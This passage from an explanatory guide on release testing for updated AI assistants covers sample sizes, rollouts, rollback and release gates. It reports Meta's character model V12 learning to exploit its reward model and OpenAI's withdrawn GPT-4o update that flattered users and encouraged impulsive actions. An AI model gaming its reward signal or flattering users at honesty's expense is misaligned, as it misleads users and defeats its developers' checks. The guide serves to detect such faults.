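The same applies to a policy change. If a shop cuts its refund window from 14 days to 7, only a refund request made between days 8 and 14 can show that a model still follows the old policy.

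A team should also compare each candidate with the best earlier version, not just the latest, because small losses that a gate allows between versions can add up to a large one. *Sports Agent* (2026) scored 30 successive versions of a data-analysis assistant on one fixed test set. The score rose from 78.2 to 89.0 but fluctuated, peaking at 89.5 in version 19.

In a simulated conversation, unlike a fixed transcript, the candidate's replies affect what happens next. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes developers testing their agent on simulated users. The agent's pass rate rose from about 57% to 70% over two weeks of repairs.

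In expert trial use, people who know how the assistant should behave talk to it freely. They can notice a fault that nobody thought to test for, but they can't hold many conversations. If a fault appears in 1% of conversations, an expert who holds 50 has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

An online experiment randomly assigns users to the old or new version and runs both at the same time. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, tested a support agent whose prompts a program keeps revising. Over two weeks, the share of product questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations completed without one rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. These shares can also rise because customers give up before reaching a person, so the team tracked satisfaction scores too, which didn't get worse. The control group had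 the original hand-written agent, so the experiment supports the new system as a whole but doesn't show that each weekly update was safe.

In a staged rollout, the new version might serve 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Suppose it issues a wrong refund in one conversation out of 2,000. A 300-case test has a 14% chance of revealing this. If an operator handles 100,000 conversations a day and sends 1% of them to the new version for a week, there is a 97% chance of at least one wrong refund, though someone still has to notice it.

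*Rollback* means restoring the earlier version. LinkedIn stores prompts and search settings as numbered versions so it can return to the previous one. But rollback doesn't recover money already paid out, and the restored model has to continue conversations that already contain false promises from the newer model.

### How many cases and ratings a test needs

A model can pass every test case and still fail in use. If it fails 1% of the time, it has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 independent cases without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰). With no failures in 300 cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1% at 95% confidence. For any large test with no failures, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

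The same calculation applies to releases. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* reports that no version its gate approved had to be rolled back, over a period with just over 20 internal releases. Even if the gate had approved 20 of them, the true rollback rate could be as high as 14%.

Small changes in satisfaction need far more data. To compare two versions whose true satisfaction rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

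$$
n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}
$$

ratings. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For a fall from 80%:

| Satisfaction of the new version | Ratings needed per group |
|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 77% | 2,900 |
| 75% | 1,100 |

Most company assistants can't collect that many ratings. NVIDIA's employees gave 1,224 thumbs ratings in three months, and at that rate detecting a one-point change would take more than ten years. A smaller operator can either test only for large drops or use an outcome that exists for every conversation, such as whether the customer contacted support again.

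Several ratings from the same person also provide less evidence than the same number of ratings from different people. When Wang and colleagues accounted for users with more than one conversation, the test statistic for cancellations fell from 10.0 to 8.1, equivalent to losing about a third of the data. The result was still clear, but the same correction could make a borderline result inconclusive.

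Regression sets have an advantage here because both versions answer the same cases, and only the cases whose result changed matter to the comparison. Suppose a candidate has six more failures than the deployed version. If it newly fails six cases and newly passes none, chance would produce a split that uneven only 3% of the time. If it newly fails 12 and newly passes six, the figure is 24%. The difference in total failures is six either way, so the team needs to save the result for each case.

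### Why regression cases must stay out of training

A model trained on the blender conversation may pass that test and still invent a refund for a cracked vase. The team should therefore split the cases of each kind of failure into training and test sets before anyone writes a fix, and keep near-copies in the same set. If the team later trains on a test case, it needs to replace that case in the test set.

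If the same judge guides the training and scores the test, the model can learn what that judge rewards, even when the training and test conversations are separate. CARE also has this risk, and something similar happened at Meta.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built seven versions of it before the public launch in July 2024 and eight more by March 2025, all based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

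Before launch, the team relied mainly on people who compared replies side by side. They preferred each version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. The win rate against GPT-4o rose from 38.5% for V2 to 46.2% for V7. Small live tests of V2, V3 and V4 also showed gains, though some could have been due to chance.

After launch, each round began with recent user conversations. The team filtered out private and unsafe material, dropped near-duplicates and capped each character's share of the sample at 3%. Annotators then ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team retrained its reward models on these rankings and used the reward models to train the next chat model.

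The reward models went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of the pairs in the newest batch from that period, but on only 57.2% of the pairs in the October batch. Random guessing would give 50%. A model retrained with the October data reached 72.1% on the October batch. In a live test, engagement depth was 10.6% higher when reinforcement learning used prompts from the latest version's conversations instead of older versions' conversations.

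The team also found that noisy labels can hide an improvement. With one annotator's label per pair, a reward model scored 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, which make an easier test, its score rose from 66.8% to 70.9%.

For the live tests, the team typically gave the new version and the current one 10% of traffic each for a week. *Breadth* measures how often users were active during the week, and *depth* measures the total engagement of users who were active at all. Depth can mislead, because a version that drives casual users away can raise the average among those who remain. Each win rate in this table is the share of replies that a reward model preferred to the previous version's.

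| Version | Win rate, internal conversations (%) | Win rate, user conversations (%) | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | 49.7 | 52.2 | −0.38 | +3.5 |
| V9 | 59.4 | 53.6 | +1.73 | +1.4 |
| V10 | 65.8 | 63.7 | +2.09 | +3.8 |
| V11 | 63.7 | 66.5 | +4.47 | +18.2 |
| V12 | 43.7 | 70.7 | +0.05 | −2.9 |
| V13 | 57.3 | 58.8 | +2.12 | +19.4 |
| V14 | 57.3 | 68.1 | +8.8 | +11.2 |
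| V15 | 50.3 | 55.7 | +0.41 | +5.0 |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures according to Nie and colleagues' table, although their text says seven. Only four of those six had statistically significant gains on both. The team credits image generation, introduced in V9, with a 1.7% rise in breadth, nearly all of that version's gain, so not every gain came from better replies.

V12 had the highest win rate on user conversations, yet breadth stayed flat and depth fell. The team concludes that the chat model had learned to exploit the reward model. A second kind of reward model, which compares two replies directly, was meant to guard against this, but it also preferred V12 in 66.8% of cases. Both reward models had learned from the same preference data, so they probably shared the weakness. CARE's V1 also improved offline while its live results got worse. Both cases show that offline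 scores can't replace a live test.

After V12, the team set a rule that win rates should stay below 65%. V14 broke this rule with a win rate of 68.1%, although according to the report the later versions kept to it. V14 had the largest gain in breadth. The rule would also have stopped V11. The 27-point gap between V12's two win rates looks like a better warning sign, since no other version had a gap above 11 points. But it is based on a single failure, and a team that picks its warning sign after seeing the results can easily pick one that worked by luck.

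The team optimized for engagement throughout, which doesn't measure whether a character's statements were true or whether people benefited from the time they spent. The team checked safety separately, but a week-long test can't show whether someone comes to depend on a chatbot over months. In customer service, higher engagement can even mean worse service, because a customer who needs ten messages to get a refund counts as more engaged than one who needs two.

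The team also tried predicting thumbs-up ratings, but these favoured goodbyes over clarifying questions, much as the hearts did in Meta's other experiment. It therefore used the predictions only to help choose training examples, not as a direct reward, whereas OpenAI did use thumbs ratings as a reward.

### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty is called *sycophancy*.

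The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Teams that test changes separately therefore also need to test them together.

The offline tests generally looked good, and so did the live comparison with a small number of users. But that comparison relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage. If training rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings, getting more of them in a live test is weak evidence that the model has improved in any other way.

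Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' unease. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from current and former employees. Of the few candidates that reached live testing, this one stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to continue the conversation and praise the user.

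By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic, which OpenAI's posts don't mention. According to their report, OpenAI kept that version partly to avoid losing gains in maths, science and coding. An operator planning a rollback should therefore check that the earlier version doesn't have a milder form of the same fault.

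OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert trials and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if live results look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's judgment.

### Who can stop a release

At Keeta, a person has to approve each version, and Jiang and colleagues say the previous one stays available as a fallback. At Meta, a version must pass both automatic safety tests and a review by people who try to provoke unsafe replies. Neither report explains who may refuse a release for a reason that no test covers.

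For a customer-service assistant, a sensible arrangement would have the owner of the refund policy approve the policy cases, an engineer confirm that rollback works, and one named person make the final decision. The people who trained the model shouldn't be the only ones to approve it.

A person who vetoes a release must be able to stop it even when the average score is good, and should show others a few conversations that illustrate the problem. The release should then wait long enough for someone to test the objection. In April 2025, OpenAI could have written 200 prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan and run both versions on them. If the old model had endorsed 40 of the plans and the new one 80, the difference would have been far larger than chance would explain, and would have supported the testers' feeling. Recording each veto and its test result would show whose objections tend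 to be right.

### How testing for flattery has changed

A few months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported two measurements of sycophancy, which *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes. The offline score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The rough agreement between the offline and live results makes the offline test more credible as a release check. OpenAI has since added a test of emotional reliance on the chatbot, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

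A single test doesn't cover every form of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, which measure whether a model repeats the user's opinions, protects the user's self-image, or abandons a right answer when the user objects. A model that keeps its correct factual answers when challenged could still praise a reckless plan, so a test of facts alone might have missed much of what went wrong in April 2025.

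Like the refund test, a sycophancy test needs counterpart cases, in which the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a benchmark that labels the validity of each user claim, so that justified agreement doesn't count as flattery.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading models as of September 2026. Every model gave more reasons for the user's initial leaning than against it, and newer models were no more or less sycophantic than older ones. A release test that only requires a new model to be no more sycophantic than the current one would therefore allow much of this sycophancy to remain.

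OpenAI has also developed a method, *Deployment Simulation*, to look for problems that nobody has written a test for. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. It then searches the new replies for bad behaviour and estimates how often each kind will occur after release.

The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this method on four GPT-5-series models with about 1.3 million conversations, and that it fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at real usage. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The method was also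 closer to the true rate than assuming the previous model's rate would continue, but only in 8 of 11 such cases, and chance alone could produce a result at least that good about one time in nine.

The method works worst when the assistant uses tools, because the result depends on systems outside the conversation. It also replays earlier turns written by the old model, so it can't test how a candidate handles its own earlier mistakes. For both reasons, an assistant that issues refunds still has to be tested with a simulated order system.

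### Weighing scores together or blocking on one failure

A *combined-score gate* adds several results together and compares the total with the deployed version's. A *single-failure gate* sets a limit for each result and rejects any candidate that breaks one.

The case for combining scores is that test results are noisy and most updates involve trade-offs. If a gate has ten independent limits and a good candidate has a 5% chance of failing each one by chance, the gate will reject about 40% of good candidates. A rule that allowed no loss on either half of CARE's release score would have rejected V2, V4 and V5, even though V5 had fewer than half as many confirmed failures as V4. Applying the rule to individual conversations would be even worse, because a model that passes each of 300 cases 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of passing them all in one run.

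*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested a release gate with strict limits on deliberately damaged versions of an assistant that handles support tickets. Removing key safety rules from the assistant's prompt lowered the share of replies that followed policy by more than 90 percentage points, and the gate rejected the change. It also rejected a subtler change that lowered policy compliance on one set of 60 tickets by 2 points, or about one ticket. A gate this strict will probably also reject harmless changes.

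Single-failure gates are useful because gains on some measures can hide a loss on another when scores are averaged. From V8 to V14, Meta's character model fell from 70.0% to 55.8% on MBPP, a programming test, while the plain average of its ten general benchmarks only slipped from 78.6% to 78.4% because other scores rose. The drop may not matter to Meta, since few people ask a chat character to write code. But with the same averaging, a warmer tone could offset wrong refunds, as it can in CARE's release score.

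Combining everything into one number can also make the measurement worse. Wang and colleagues checked automatic ratings of 100 support chats against human labels. An evaluator that scored accuracy, relevance and completeness separately matched the humans in 87% of cases, while one that gave only an overall score matched them in 67%.

A team can use both gates by setting separate limits on a few severe failures, such as false refund claims, unsafe advice and flattery of dangerous plans, and then using the combined score to choose among the candidates that meet those limits. The limits should be fixed rather than relative to the current model, which may already be poor. For example, OpenAI's March version of GPT-4o would have been a lenient standard for flattery.

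The burden of proof should also differ. For tone, the team can reject a candidate only when the loss is larger than chance would explain. For false refund claims, the team needs evidence that the candidate's rate is below the limit. If the limit is 1%, that takes about 300 relevant cases with no failures, or more if the team wants to tolerate one. When a case fails, the team can run it several times on both versions to find out whether the fault is new.
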